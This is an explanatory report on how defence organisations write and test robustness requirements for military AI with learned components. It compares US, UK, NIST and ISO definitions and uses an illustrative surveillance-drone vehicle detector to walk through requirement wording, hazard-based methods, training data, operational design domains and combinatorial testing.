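# Robustness Requirements for Military AI: How They Are Written, How They Are Checked, and What They Miss

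## What robustness means in military AI policy and in engineering

A military AI system is robust if it keeps working acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. Commanders who field a system and officials who buy it need to know whether it will still work when the weather, terrain or enemy differs from what the developers expected, and who has checked. Defence organisations address this mainly through requirements, which state in checkable terms what a system must do, under which conditions and how well. A robustness requirement specifies the performance a system must maintain when its inputs or operating conditions change in stated ways.

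Engineers know how to run such a check on software that programmers wrote as explicit rules. But many AI systems contain a learned component, whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of writing out. For example, a small surveillance drone might carry a learned vehicle detector that draws boxes around trucks and armoured vehicles in the camera image. An operator on the ground would use the boxes to decide where to look next.

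### Checking software that people wrote

The same imaginary drone also runs conventional software, and one requirement might be that it turns for home once the battery falls below 30 per cent. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive for AI projects, describes what engineers traditionally expect in such a case. They start from the requirements on the whole system and derive high-level software requirements, which set out what the software must do. From those they derive low-level requirements, which set out how the software will do it, and they link each one to the code and to its verification. An engineer can then trace the battery requirement to the line of code that compares the reading with 30 and to the tests that feed in 31, 30 and 29, or trace that line back to the requirement that explains it.

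An engineer can also read the code to see how the program handles inputs that were not tested. A reading of 17 takes the same branch as a reading of 29, so nobody has to test every value. Conventional programs do change behaviour abruptly, but at conditions that a programmer wrote down, and a tester can place cases on either side of them. Large programs still contain faults that no test exposes, but when a test fails, there is usually a line of code to repair.

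The check on the battery rule is an example of verification, which establishes whether a system meets its written requirements. Validation establishes whether a system that meets its requirements does what its users need, so it tests the requirements as much as the system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, gives a hypothetical example of the difference. Under a contract for a chemical agent detector, the contractor is rewarded only for a high probability of detecting an attack. Training then penalises missed attacks heavily, and the false alarm rate tends to rise, possibly until troops cannot use the device on real missions. That detector would pass verification because it meets the contract's requirement, but fail validation because troops cannot use it.

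### What goes missing when behaviour comes from data

The problem arises with machine learning, but not with everything called AI. The Department of Defense considers expert systems and other programs made of human-readable rules "just software", and standard software testing applies to them. In machine learning, developers run a process that adjusts a model over a large number of examples, with corrective feedback for wrong outputs, until it performs the task well enough. The illustrative detector, for example, has no line of code for "truck". A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that this process adjusts, and most of them have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the task.

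Requirements therefore often cannot be traced to code. A programme office can still write "detect trucks" as a high-level requirement, but the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that at the next step down, engineers working with machine learning often lose traceability in both directions, and that it becomes difficult to ensure that the software meets the system requirements passed to it. The ministry instead looks at how the model was developed, in effect using the data in place of low-level requirements. Where a high-level requirement does not break down into low-level ones, the project must show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet its intent. The high-level requirements must also describe the operating context, including the distributions of the training and test data.

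The quality of that substitute depends on how well the data cover the conditions of use. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, calls a dataset sound if every sample is a legitimate example of an input, and complete if the samples cover all potential inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve. Real conditions are too varied and change too often for one dataset to represent them all, and outside simulation nobody can collect data on a scenario that has not yet occurred. Developers fill gaps with synthetic data, but the gaps are hard to find. The committee warns that even after such repairs, deployed models can perform in unexpected ways when operational conditions change. The usual remedy is retraining, which produces a new version that needs its own evaluation.

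Inferring how an AI system will behave between test points is also less reliable. Testers of physical equipment do not measure every condition either, but they know that an aircraft's behaviour generally changes smoothly within its limits of altitude, speed and weather, and they know where the exceptions are. The Department of Defense cites the rapid changes in aircraft and artillery performance near the speed of sound, and the sharp decline of two-way voice communication as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. Testers can therefore measure at well-chosen points and estimate the rest, a practice called design of experiments. It assumes that the response between the points is continuous and that the estimation error is bounded.

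Learned models do not always satisfy those assumptions. With many common techniques, a small change in the input can produce a sudden, large change in the output, which engineers call brittleness. Performance can become unacceptable intermittently throughout the operating range, not only at its edges. In most cases no theory predicts where this will happen, so testers cannot plan around it as they can around the sound barrier. The Department of Defense concludes that design of experiments tends to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss their worst behaviour. If the illustrative detector finds trucks at 500 metres and at 1,000, it will probably perform similarly at 750, but the two results do not guarantee it.

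The UK Ministry of Defence does not think any of this rules out using AI. It considers AI's ability to handle inputs so numerous and complex that traditional software performs poorly a key strength, though the number and complexity of those inputs also make it impossible to list every test case. The ministry judges AI by its performance. It holds that testing can establish the overall level of risk even when nobody can explain individual decisions, and that some systems can tolerate wrong outputs as long as the overall outcome is acceptable. Projects must not adopt AI where gaps in assurance leave too much risk. This position is reasonable for a system in steady use, but it is weaker as an argument about robustness, because an overall risk figure describes the conditions in which testers measured it, and the buyer is asking about other conditions.

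### What the official texts promise

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks reinforced them in a memorandum of May 2021. The principle most directly relevant to robustness, called "Reliable", does not use the word "robust" and covers only the uses defined for a system. Under it, AI capabilities will have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department will test and assure their safety, security and effectiveness "within those defined uses" over their entire life cycle.

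Emelia Probasco, in a 2022 paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that the department's guidance left out robustness even though AI systems were widely acknowledged to be brittle. She also thought that "Reliable" combined properties that engineers have to verify separately, and omitted consistency over time. Her example is software that at first recognises mobile missile carriers correctly 99.99 per cent of the time but later drifts to 98 per cent, which raises its errors from one to 200 in every 10,000.

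For better definitions, Probasco pointed to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose framework for managing AI risk was then still a draft. The published version, in NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), takes its wording from TS 5723 (2022), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It defines reliability as a system's ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", and robustness as its ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The difference that matters here is that reliability refers to given conditions, while robustness refers to circumstances that the definition leaves unspecified. NIST also extends the goal of robustness to uses that nobody initially anticipated, and asks that a system in an unexpected setting perform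 in ways that minimise potential harm to people.

The UK Ministry of Defence's official principle of reliability calls for robustness without defining it, and the 2024 directive supplies the definition. The principle, which *What does Reliability mean in the context of AI development*, a page of a training tool for UK defence projects, reproduces in full, requires systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Reliable systems must "fulfil their intended design and deployment criteria" and perform as expected within acceptable parameters, which the ministry must regularly review and test, particularly when systems learn or move to new contexts. The principle also asks for security, including cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. The directive defines robustness as a system's ability to "handle inputs outside of its intended design and respond appropriately". The ministry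 therefore treats meeting the design criteria as part of reliability and uses robustness to describe how a system handles inputs it was not designed for.

The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with, and complementary to, NATO's Principles of Responsible Use for AI in Defence. That description compares the two sets as a whole, so it does not establish that NATO's principle of reliability includes the British definition of "robust". The details were still unsettled when the ministry issued its directive in November 2024. It called ethical and technical interoperability with its partners "a live discussion", and NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard.

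By 2025, American guidance had closed the gap that Probasco found, at least for testers. The Department of Defense now reports two technical meanings of "robustness". Some communities mean that small changes in the input do not change the output. Others mean that worst-case performance is still acceptable. The department adds a mission-based definition, under which a design is robust to the extent that it avoids unacceptable performance "across the entire mission context". Its glossary goes further and defines robustness as avoiding unacceptably poor performance "regardless of inputs or mission context".

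### Listed changes and unexpected ones

These wordings express two different ideas. One is that a system keeps meeting its specification under listed changes, such as haze up to a stated density or a stated amount of camera blur. The other is that it copes with conditions nobody listed. The official texts divide as follows.

| Text | What must hold | Under which conditions | Which idea |
|---|---|---|---|
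| US "Reliable" principle | Safety, security, effectiveness | Defined uses | Listed changes, if the defined use includes them |
| UK reliability principle | Design and deployment criteria, within acceptable parameters | Intended use, with regular review | Listed changes, if the criteria include them |
| UK Ministry of Defence directive, "robust" | An appropriate response | Inputs outside the intended design | Unexpected conditions |
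| ISO/IEC definition of robustness | The level of performance | "A variety of circumstances" | Either, depending on who specifies the variety |
| NIST's extension | Appropriate function and the least possible harm | Unanticipated uses, unexpected settings | Unexpected conditions |
| Department of Defense glossary | No unacceptably poor performance | Any input or mission context | Both |

The texts also differ in what they require of the system. The ISO/IEC definition requires it to maintain its level of performance. The British directive requires only an appropriate response, which could be a warning or a shutdown, so a system that has stopped doing its job may still count as robust under that definition.

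A tester can work systematically only through the listed conditions, for example by reproducing a stated density of haze, measuring the detector's performance and recording a pass or a failure. Unlisted conditions cannot be tested this way, because including a condition in a test plan puts it on a list. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that it is unlikely anyone can identify all the possible inputs outside the intended design. Its binding clause is therefore narrower than its definition, and requires projects to define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected" inputs outside the design. A separate clause requires them to demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work.

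Suppose the specification for the illustrative drone covers clear air and light haze. Dense fog is outside the specification but foreseeable, so the directive would require the supplier to show what the detector does in it. A warning to the operator that the detector's boxes are no longer dependable might be enough. The ministry's definition of robustness also covers a new kind of decoy that no one on the project has imagined, even though nobody could have included it in a test.

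People who work with these texts easily move from one idea to the other. The training tool, a collaboration with the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is not policy but is meant to prompt discussion in the project teams that develop military AI. Its general page on reliability distinguishes reliability, which applies within defined operational parameters, from robustness, which applies beyond the intended design. Its companion page, *Measuring Robustness*, first applies the phrase about design and deployment criteria to robustness, then a few lines later tells developers to "anticipate edge cases and unforeseen inputs". It recommends simulating rare but possible events, which somebody has already foreseen.

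This ambiguity matters in contracts. A supplier who promises a "robust" detector can mean that slight changes to an image don't move the bounding boxes it draws, which is correct under one of the technical usages that the Department of Defense records. The commander may take the same word to mean that the detector will work in a winter campaign in a country where nobody collected training images.

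## Writing a robustness requirement for a learned component

The two sides can avoid that misunderstanding by replacing the word "robust" with a claim that a test could disprove. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), a philosophical analysis of how machine-learning researchers use the term, divides such a claim into four parts. The target is what must stay stable, most often the model's performance in use. The modifier is what changes, most often the conditions in which the model works. The domain is the range of changes the claim covers, and the tolerance is how far the target may move.

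Nobody can check a claim that lacks one of these parts. If a contract requires stable detection in haze but gives no domain, the supplier can test in thin mist and pass the detector, and the buyer can test in a whiteout and fail it. If it gives no tolerance, they can see the same two-point drop in the same test and disagree about whether it matters. Few applications need perfect stability, and the right tolerance depends on what is at stake. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much tighter tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

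For a requirement on performance, the four parts fit into one line:

*P*₀ − *P*(*d*) ≤ *τ*, for every *d* in *D*

*P* is a performance measure, such as the percentage of armoured vehicles that a detector finds, and *P*₀ is its value in reference conditions. *D* is the list of disturbances with their permitted strengths, *d* is any entry on that list, and *P*(*d*) is performance under that disturbance. The tolerance, *τ* (tau), is the largest loss the buyer accepts. If the detector finds 90 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 86 per cent in haze, it loses 4 percentage points, which passes with a tolerance of 5 and fails with a tolerance of 3. Because the requirement must hold for every entry, a good result in one condition cannot make up for a bad one in another.

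The original formula by Freiesleben and Grote limits any change in the target, so a detector that improved sharply in haze could fail. The version above limits only losses. Their formula also treats each disturbance as an intervention, meaning that someone imposes it and leaves everything else alone. If a tester compares hazy and clear photographs from an archive, and the crews happened to take the hazy ones from further away, the comparison mixes the effect of haze with the effect of distance. To isolate the effect of haze, the tester has to add haze to the same scenes or fly the same route in both kinds of weather.

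### Rewriting "robust in battlefield conditions"

Suppose the draft specification for the example drone says that its vehicle detector "shall be robust in battlefield conditions". The figures and division of labour below are also illustrative, and real programmes allocate these decisions differently.

The commanders who will use the drone set the performance target, because they will face the consequences of the detector's errors. They worry that it will miss armoured vehicles and that it will label civilian trucks as armoured vehicles. Mislabelling a truck could endanger civilians, so a legal adviser joins the discussion. Together they ask for a detector that finds at least 90 per cent of armoured vehicles and labels at most 1 per cent of civilian trucks as armoured vehicles.

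Test engineers then have to define what they will count. If the drone films a tank for 100 frames and the detector boxes it in 10 of them, the detection rate is 10 per cent if they count frames and 100 per cent if they count tanks. The engineers decide to count each vehicle once per pass, and to count a label only if it stays on the operator's screen for at least a second.

The engineers also describe the reference conditions: daylight, clear air and a range of 300 to 1,000 metres. Operators who know the region name the disturbances they expect, and the engineers turn each one into a quantity with a limit. "Haze" becomes visibility of at least 3 kilometres, "camera shake" becomes blur of up to 5 pixels, and "low sun" becomes a sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. The programme office decides how long the list can be, because each disturbance adds to the cost of testing.

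The tolerance goes back to the commanders. They accept a loss of 5 percentage points in detection, because the operator also watches the picture, but they will not relax the limit on civilian trucks. The requirement now reads:

> In daylight, in clear air and at ranges of 300 to 1,000 metres, the detector shall find at least 90 per cent of armoured vehicles that are at least half visible, and shall label at most 1 per cent of civilian trucks as armoured vehicles. The detection rate shall be at least 85 per cent, and the 1 per cent limit shall still apply, under any one of these disturbances: haze with visibility of at least 3 kilometres, image blur of up to 5 pixels, or a sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon. Each vehicle counts once per pass, and a label counts if it stays on the screen for at least one second.

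The phrase "below the required 90 per cent" specifies that *P*₀ is the performance the buyer required, rather than the performance the tester measured. The formula alone leaves this open. Suppose detector A finds 90 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 86 per cent in haze, while detector B finds 98 and 91 per cent. B is better in both conditions, but if the tester counts losses from the measured figure, B loses 7 points and fails, while A loses 4 and passes. Counting from the required 90 per cent sets a floor of 85, which both detectors clear. However, a detector that falls from 99 per cent to 85 also passes, even though such a steep drop suggests that slightly thicker haze might make it fail. A programme can therefore require the supplier to report the measured drop as well.

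The text still does not specify what "the detector" includes. A tester can check the model alone with stored images, but testing it together with the camera, the video link and the operator's screen requires flying the drone. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, say that a robustness claim must name the object under assessment as well as the expected behaviour, the pass mark and the conditions. They also point out that results under one type of change do not establish robustness under another, so a pass in haze does not show that the detector is robust to blur.

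Owotogbe and colleagues mainly study auditing, in which someone judges whether the available evidence supports a claim. They found 2,890 publications and other records, kept the 74 that met their criteria, and derived 43 "meta-requirements", statements of what any method for auditing robustness should support. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings expressed agreement or strong agreement, and the practitioners' comments led to a 44th meta-requirement, on external components and supply chains, which has not been rated. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated how well the set works in real audits. The ratings are good evidence that practitioners consider the list relevant, but a defence buyer can't infer from them whether an auditor who follows it would catch more unsupported claims than one who doesn't.

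### Deriving requirements from hazards

The commanders in the illustration chose their two errors by discussion. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) describe a more systematic method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, which starts from the ways the whole system could cause harm. AMLAS comes from the University of York and addresses safety-critical uses such as cars and healthcare. It produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The method has six stages. It yields 34 pieces of evidence according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to a car's pedestrian emergency brake.

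In the first two stages, engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system and work out how a wrong output from the learned component could contribute to each. They then give the component a safety requirement in operational terms that do not depend on machine learning. In the guidance's example, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres away. The Department of Defense similarly treats AI in military capabilities as a design choice, which should not itself appear as a capability requirement.

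In the second stage, engineers translate the operational requirement into quantities measurable on the model. For the crossing, they might require the model to place a feature within 5 pixels of its true position and to identify whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. AMLAS makes robustness requirements compulsory alongside these performance requirements. Hawkins and colleagues suggest finding the robustness requirements by listing the ways inputs can vary, including differences among the people or objects, external factors such as weather and sensor limits, and the technology's known failure modes.

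The sample robustness requirements are less complete than the performance ones. One requires the component to perform as required in "the defined range of lighting conditions", but leaves that range to be defined in another document. Another requires it to identify a person whatever their pose. This sets no limits on pose, so a supplier cannot tell whether it covers someone crouching behind a suitcase. The samples show the format, but a tester would have to add limits before using them.

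In the drone illustration, one hazard is that the operator reports a civilian truck to an artillery unit as an armoured vehicle. AMLAS lets engineers take into account that a person looks at the image first, which may justify a less demanding requirement on the detector, though they must also allow for people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The 1 per cent limit addresses this hazard, while the 90 per cent figure mostly sets the performance that makes the drone worth flying. Both are necessary, because a detector that never used the label "armoured vehicle" would meet the 1 per cent limit. Hawkins and colleagues likewise warn that a system without acceptable overall performance may be safe but is not fit for purpose.

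AMLAS takes the system-level safety requirements as correct and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system, so it cannot correct a mistake in the hazard analysis. If nobody on the drone project thought of ambulances, that omission would remain through every later stage.

Four years later, in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) argued that engineers should not list performance and robustness requirements separately. The group, which includes one of the method's original developers, attaches an explicit set of operating conditions to each performance requirement. The crossing example now ends with "under all conditions defined in" and a reference to a row in a table. Each row combines the states of several camera problems, such as a misplaced sensor, an obstruction and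 a scratched lens. A tester can look up the row to see which conditions to reproduce.

This improves on "the defined range" because it specifies the conditions under which each performance figure applies. But the paper is a position paper about car cameras and reports no experiments, and its one worked requirement refers to the row in which nothing is wrong with the camera. Some of the condition states also depend on the result they are supposed to test. A scratch is "low" if the AI can tolerate it and "high" if it impairs detection, so a requirement to work with low scratches is met by definition and a requirement to work with high ones is impossible to meet. To make such requirements testable, engineers would have to define the states by something they can measure on the lens, such as the length or depth of the scratch.

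### Why the numbers are hard to justify

A requirement can have all four parts and still contain the wrong numbers. The AMLAS guidance gives the 0.93 in its example without deriving it from the risk to pedestrians. The drone's figures of 90 and 1 per cent have the same problem until someone connects them to what happens on a mission.

That connection depends on facts outside the requirement. Suppose that in one week the illustrative drone passes over 20 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian trucks. A detector that exactly meets the requirement finds 18 of the armoured vehicles and mislabels 20 trucks as armoured vehicles, so more than half of its "armoured vehicle" labels are wrong. In a week with the same number of armoured vehicles but only 200 civilian trucks, it mislabels 2 trucks, and nine in ten of those labels are right. The detector has the same error rates in both weeks, but in the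 first an operator would soon learn to ignore it. To justify the 1 per cent limit, the programme office would need an estimate of civilian traffic, which neither the software supplier nor the test team is likely to have.

A programme can check such figures early by simulating a system that meets the proposed requirements and observing the results. Hawkins and colleagues list this, alongside expert review, as a common way to validate requirements. For the drone, the programme could show operators simulated video in which the boxes are wrong at exactly the permitted rates. If the operators still report civilian trucks as targets too often, the programme learns that the limit is too loose before it pays anyone to train a model.

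The figures must also reflect that some errors are more harmful than others. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less dangerous than reading it as 70, though both count as one misclassification. A single score does not show such differences. The Department of Defense gives the example of a model that always predicts no imminent terrorist attack, which would be 99.99999 per cent accurate and useless. It also criticises the F1 score, a popular measure combining the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real objects that it finds. F1 gives the two shares equal importance, but a commander usually cares more about one of them and finds some levels of either unacceptable.

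The chemical agent detector in the previous section went wrong in this way, and the department considers such mismatches between specification and mission a common failure. It doubts that developers can, in general, identify the acceptable limits of error themselves, so it suggests that they train several trial models with different penalties for each type of error. Plotting the results gives a curve that shows how many more false alarms come with each gain in detection. Commanders can then choose a point on the curve, and the right choice may not be the bend, where the trade-off appears best.

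Commanders may still be unable to quantify what they want. When a person does the job, a rule such as "avoid unnecessary risk" can stay vague, because an accountable driver or doctor interprets it case by case. Hawkins and colleagues observe that once a learned component replaces that person, designers have to interpret the rule in advance. They use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people implicitly intend and what the explicit requirements capture. They consider it very hard to write a credible set of concrete requirements for a system that works in an open environment.

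A buyer can avoid numbers by requiring that the machine do as well as a person. *Measuring Reliability*, a page of the UK training tool discussed earlier, states that AI systems that replace people or established ways of working must "at a minimum, perform as reliably as the human or traditional systems they replace". This is a sensible condition, and the buyer does not have to invent a threshold.

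The Department of Defense objects to comparative requirements such as "detects targets as well as humans" because testers struggle to establish whether a system meets them. The phrase could refer to peak performance, average performance or the frequency of bad mistakes, and the comparison could be with the best human or the average one. AI makes the comparison harder because people vary widely in skill at the tasks it is likely to take over, and learned models are brittle, so the result may depend on which images the tester used.

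The objection is convincing as advice on wording, but the comparison can still be useful. AMLAS lists the performance of an existing system as one source from which engineers can derive an acceptable level of risk. On the drone project, testers could show the same images to a group of trained operators, decide with the commanders whether to use the average or the best result, and write that percentage into the requirement. The supplier would then have a fixed figure to meet, and anyone who doubted it could check how the testers obtained it. The figure would apply only to those operators and those images, so the programme would have to repeat the exercise for conditions in which people also struggle, such as haze.

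Even a well-founded number may be too expensive to check. The department distinguishes requirements that are testable in principle from those a programme can afford to test adequately. AI makes the second group smaller because sensitive models need more test points. Confirming the drone's 1 per cent limit requires testing with many civilian trucks in every listed condition.

### Training data as an unwritten specification

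The developers of the drone use training images in place of low-level requirements to specify what an armoured vehicle looks like. The model learns whatever distinguishes the images with that label from the rest. Hawkins and colleagues note that practitioners like not having to specify everything. But rare events, including most accidents, hardly appear in the data, so the data specify almost nothing about them.

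The people who label the drone's images therefore make some of the contract's decisions, though they never see the contract. They have to decide whether an armoured ambulance is an armoured vehicle and whether to box a tank that is mostly behind a barn. Such decisions affect measured performance considerably. In a medical study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30 per cent fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled on the correct labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

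AMLAS tries to make these choices explicit through written requirements that the data be relevant to the intended use, complete across the expected conditions, accurately labelled and suitably balanced. For a car's detector, a relevance requirement might exclude images taken from the air, while one for the illustrative drone would exclude images taken from the ground. A completeness requirement might specify samples in sunlight, under cloud, by headlight and under street lighting. A reviewer can check the dataset against these requirements, which a developer might otherwise have left as assumptions.

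Balance is more complicated for military data. Developers usually want training data that statistically resemble what the system will meet, but the Department of Defense warns that many missions depend on very rare events, for which representative data are insufficient and may even be counterproductive. If the drone sees one armoured vehicle for every hundred trucks, a representative sample would contain very few of the armoured vehicles it is meant to find. A contractor may also treat training data, especially synthetic data, as valuable intellectual property and resist sharing them. A buyer who did not negotiate access cannot check this part of the specification. Department policy requires checks on the data used to develop models, but as of February 2025 it had issued no official guidance on how to comply.

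Access alone may not reveal what a model has learned from the images. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays that performed well partly because it relied on incidental details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. The labels could all have been correct, but the hooks correlated with the diagnosis in that dataset, and nothing in the data marked this as a coincidence. The same could happen to the drone if its developers photographed armoured vehicles on muddy training grounds and civilian trucks on paved roads. The detector might learn to recognise mud, pass its tests on similar images, and then label a farm truck on muddy ground as armoured.

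In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose that engineers write down what they know about cause and effect before anyone collects data. The engineers draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to their effects. The graph helps them find confounders, common causes that make two things occur together although neither causes the other. In the paper's introductory example, sunrise raises the temperature and also makes birds sing, so a model with no information about the sunrise might predict warmth from birdsong.

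They tried the method on a Siemens prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors, in three workshops with two company engineers and two academic researchers. The engineers knew that a broken fan blade makes a motor vibrate and can also reduce the airflow that cools it, so vibration and cooling faults tend to occur together. But a motor can vibrate and still be cool. The group derived two requirements from the graph: the training data must include mechanical faults with vibration but no cooling fault, and the model must never classify a cooling fault from vibration alone. A third requires examples of cooling faults at different surrounding temperatures, since warm air also heats the motor's surface.

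For the drone, an engineer would draw arrows from "training ground" to both "armoured vehicle" and "mud". The graph would show why armoured vehicles and mud appear together in the photographs, and would lead to a requirement covering armoured vehicles on paved roads and civilian trucks in mud. A list of conditions might include both mud and paved roads and still omit these combinations, because the problem is which vehicles appear on which ground.

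The graph can also supply checks for use in the field. In the motor example, vibration should be unrelated to the surrounding temperature, so if the two become correlated, the setting no longer matches the engineers' assumptions. Heyn and colleagues present all this as a vision and leave open how reliable such checks would be. Their demonstration produced requirements but did not compare models trained with and without them, so it is unknown whether the method makes a model more robust. They also give no criterion for when a graph contains enough prior knowledge. For example, an engineer who did not know where the photographs came from would have no reason to draw the arrow to "mud".

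## Describing the conditions in which the system must work

The requirement for the example drone covers haze, blur or a low sun, but only one at a time. On a winter morning, the drone may encounter all three at once, over snow, while searching for a vehicle half hidden by a barn. To decide which combinations the detector must handle, engineers describe all the conditions in which they intend it to work, called its operational design domain (ODD).

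The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE International's classification of driving automation, J3016, uses it for the conditions a driving feature is designed to handle, including limits of place, weather and time of day. A carmaker might offer hands-free driving only on motorways, in dry weather and below a set speed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) applies the term to learned components on aircraft, for which industry groups were still drafting guidelines. There the ODD is the part of a model's requirements that describes all the inputs the model may receive. Much of the difficulty with ODDs comes from the gap between describing physical conditions, such as roads and weather, and describing the data that reach the model.

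Military test guidance has adopted the idea. The UK Ministry of Defence directive discussed earlier, *JSP 936 Pt 1* (2024), requires projects to test a system across its ODD, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases. The ministry's term "approved ODD" covers only the environment in which the system has demonstrated acceptable performance. If the designers wanted the drone to work in haze with visibility down to 3 kilometres, but its detector performed acceptably only down to 5, the approved ODD would stop at 5. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses the term "performance envelope" for a similar idea.

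### Building an ODD for the drone

An ODD for the drone might start from six factors, each divided into three levels. The factors and figures are again illustrative.

| Factor | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the vehicle | 300–500 m | 500–750 m | 750–1,000 m |
| Visibility | Over 10 km (clear air) | 5–10 km (light haze) | 3–5 km (haze) |
| Image blur | Under 1 pixel | 1–3 pixels | 3–5 pixels |
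| Height of the sun | Over 40° | 20–40° | 10–20° |
| Ground | Paved road | Mud | Snow |
| Part of the vehicle hidden | None | Up to a quarter | A quarter to a half |

A combination takes one level from each row, so six factors with three levels each give 3⁶, or 729, combinations.

Engineers then remove the combinations that cannot occur. Suppose the drone will fly at 55 degrees north, in a region where snow lies only from December to March. The noon sun there does not pass 40 degrees until April, so the engineers can exclude snow under a high sun, which removes 81 combinations and leaves 648. This exclusion depends on the assumption about when snow lies. After a late snowfall in mid-April, the drone would be flying in conditions the engineers had excluded.

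Finally, the engineers state how often they expect each combination to occur. Pai considers the frequency of inputs a key part of defining an ODD, because a model's failure rate depends on it:

*P*(failure) = Σ *w*(*x*) · Pr(*x*)

Here *x* is an input, *w*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Pr(*x*) is how often the input occurs. The sum runs over all possible inputs. A model that has stopped learning always gives the same answer to the same input, so the only randomness is in which inputs arrive.

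Suppose the detector finds 92 per cent of armoured vehicles in clear air and 86 per cent in haze. If one vehicle in ten appears in haze, it finds 91.4 per cent overall, but if half do, it finds 89 per cent. The detector would therefore pass or fail an overall target of 90 per cent depending on the weather the engineers assumed.

Such assumptions also affect the targets. Pai's example is a learned component that helps warn pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. Under an earlier safety analysis, the component could contribute to at most 4 failures in 10,000 flights. Pai assumes that an aircraft encounters two such signs on an average flight, and so halves that limit to 2. By the same reasoning, an airline whose aircraft passed four signs per flight would have to halve the figure again.

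The Department of Defense asks for data that is both complete, in the sense described earlier, and representative. A dataset can meet one requirement without the other. A dataset with one image for each of the drone's 648 combinations would cover them all but misrepresent how often each occurs. Ten thousand images from ordinary flights might reflect those frequencies but include no half-hidden vehicle in snow.

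### Testing fewer combinations

Six factors is a small number for a military system. Adding a seventh with three levels would raise the drone's 729 combinations to 2,187, and twenty such factors would give about 3.5 billion. The Department of Defense lists ten factors for weather alone and estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions and scenarios.

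Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every combination of levels within small groups of factors, rather than every combination across all factors. A test plan is pairwise if every pair of levels from different factors, such as snow with haze or mud with strong blur, occurs in at least one test. The drone's full grid contains 135 such pairs, and each test covers 15 of them, one for each pair of factors. Twelve well-chosen tests can cover all 135 pairs, and 33 can cover every group of three levels from different factors. How often to repeat each test is a separate statistical question.

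The method assumes that only a few factors combine to trigger each failure. This suits much conventional software, because a programmer's rule often depends on one or two conditions, as the drone's battery rule does. But suppose the detector fails only when long range, haze, a low sun and snow coincide. Those four factors have 81 combinations, and a plan of 12 tests can include at most 12 of them. The testers would need at least 81 tests to be sure of including the one that fails.

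*Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a study listed by NIST, provides some evidence for the method. This kind of sampling significantly reduced the testing effort without becoming less effective at exposing faults that researchers had deliberately inserted into the software. That is encouraging for driver-assistance software, but inserted faults can't show how many factors combine to cause the failures that a model acquires during training.

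The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) also doubts that design of experiments can guarantee adequate coverage, because it considers the possible states of an autonomous system too complex and nonlinear. The Department of Defense nevertheless requires statistically designed tests and regards coverage as the most important problem they can address. It also advises testers to let earlier results guide later tests and to probe deliberately for weaknesses, which makes testing less dependent on a grid fixed in advance.

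Combinatorial coverage is more convincing as a way of finding gaps than as proof that none remain. It can also be applied to data. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a research poster, proposes counting which combinations of inputs appear in the data used to train and test a model. If the drone's engineers added vehicle type as a factor, the count would show that they had no photographs of armoured vehicles on paved roads or civilian trucks in mud. Unlike the causal graph, the count would reveal this even if nobody knew where the photographs came from, but only if someone had listed the ground as a factor.

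### Situation coverage for a car's camera

Situation coverage measures how many of the distinct situations a system could face are included in an evaluation. Shahbeigi and colleagues use the idea to build the tables of camera conditions mentioned earlier, in three stages. They start from a published list of thirty factors that can degrade a camera's output and exclude any that only slow the video or drop frames, because these do not alter the content of an image. Experts would then give each remaining factor two or three states and note which factors tend to occur together, as obstructions and lens scratches often do.

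In the second stage, they combine the states within each of five groups. This yields 72 situations for manufacturing differences, 36 for ageing, 108 for wear and handling, 12 for the environment and 24 for interactions with the rest of the car. In the third stage, they attach the rows to performance requirements, as in the crossing example.

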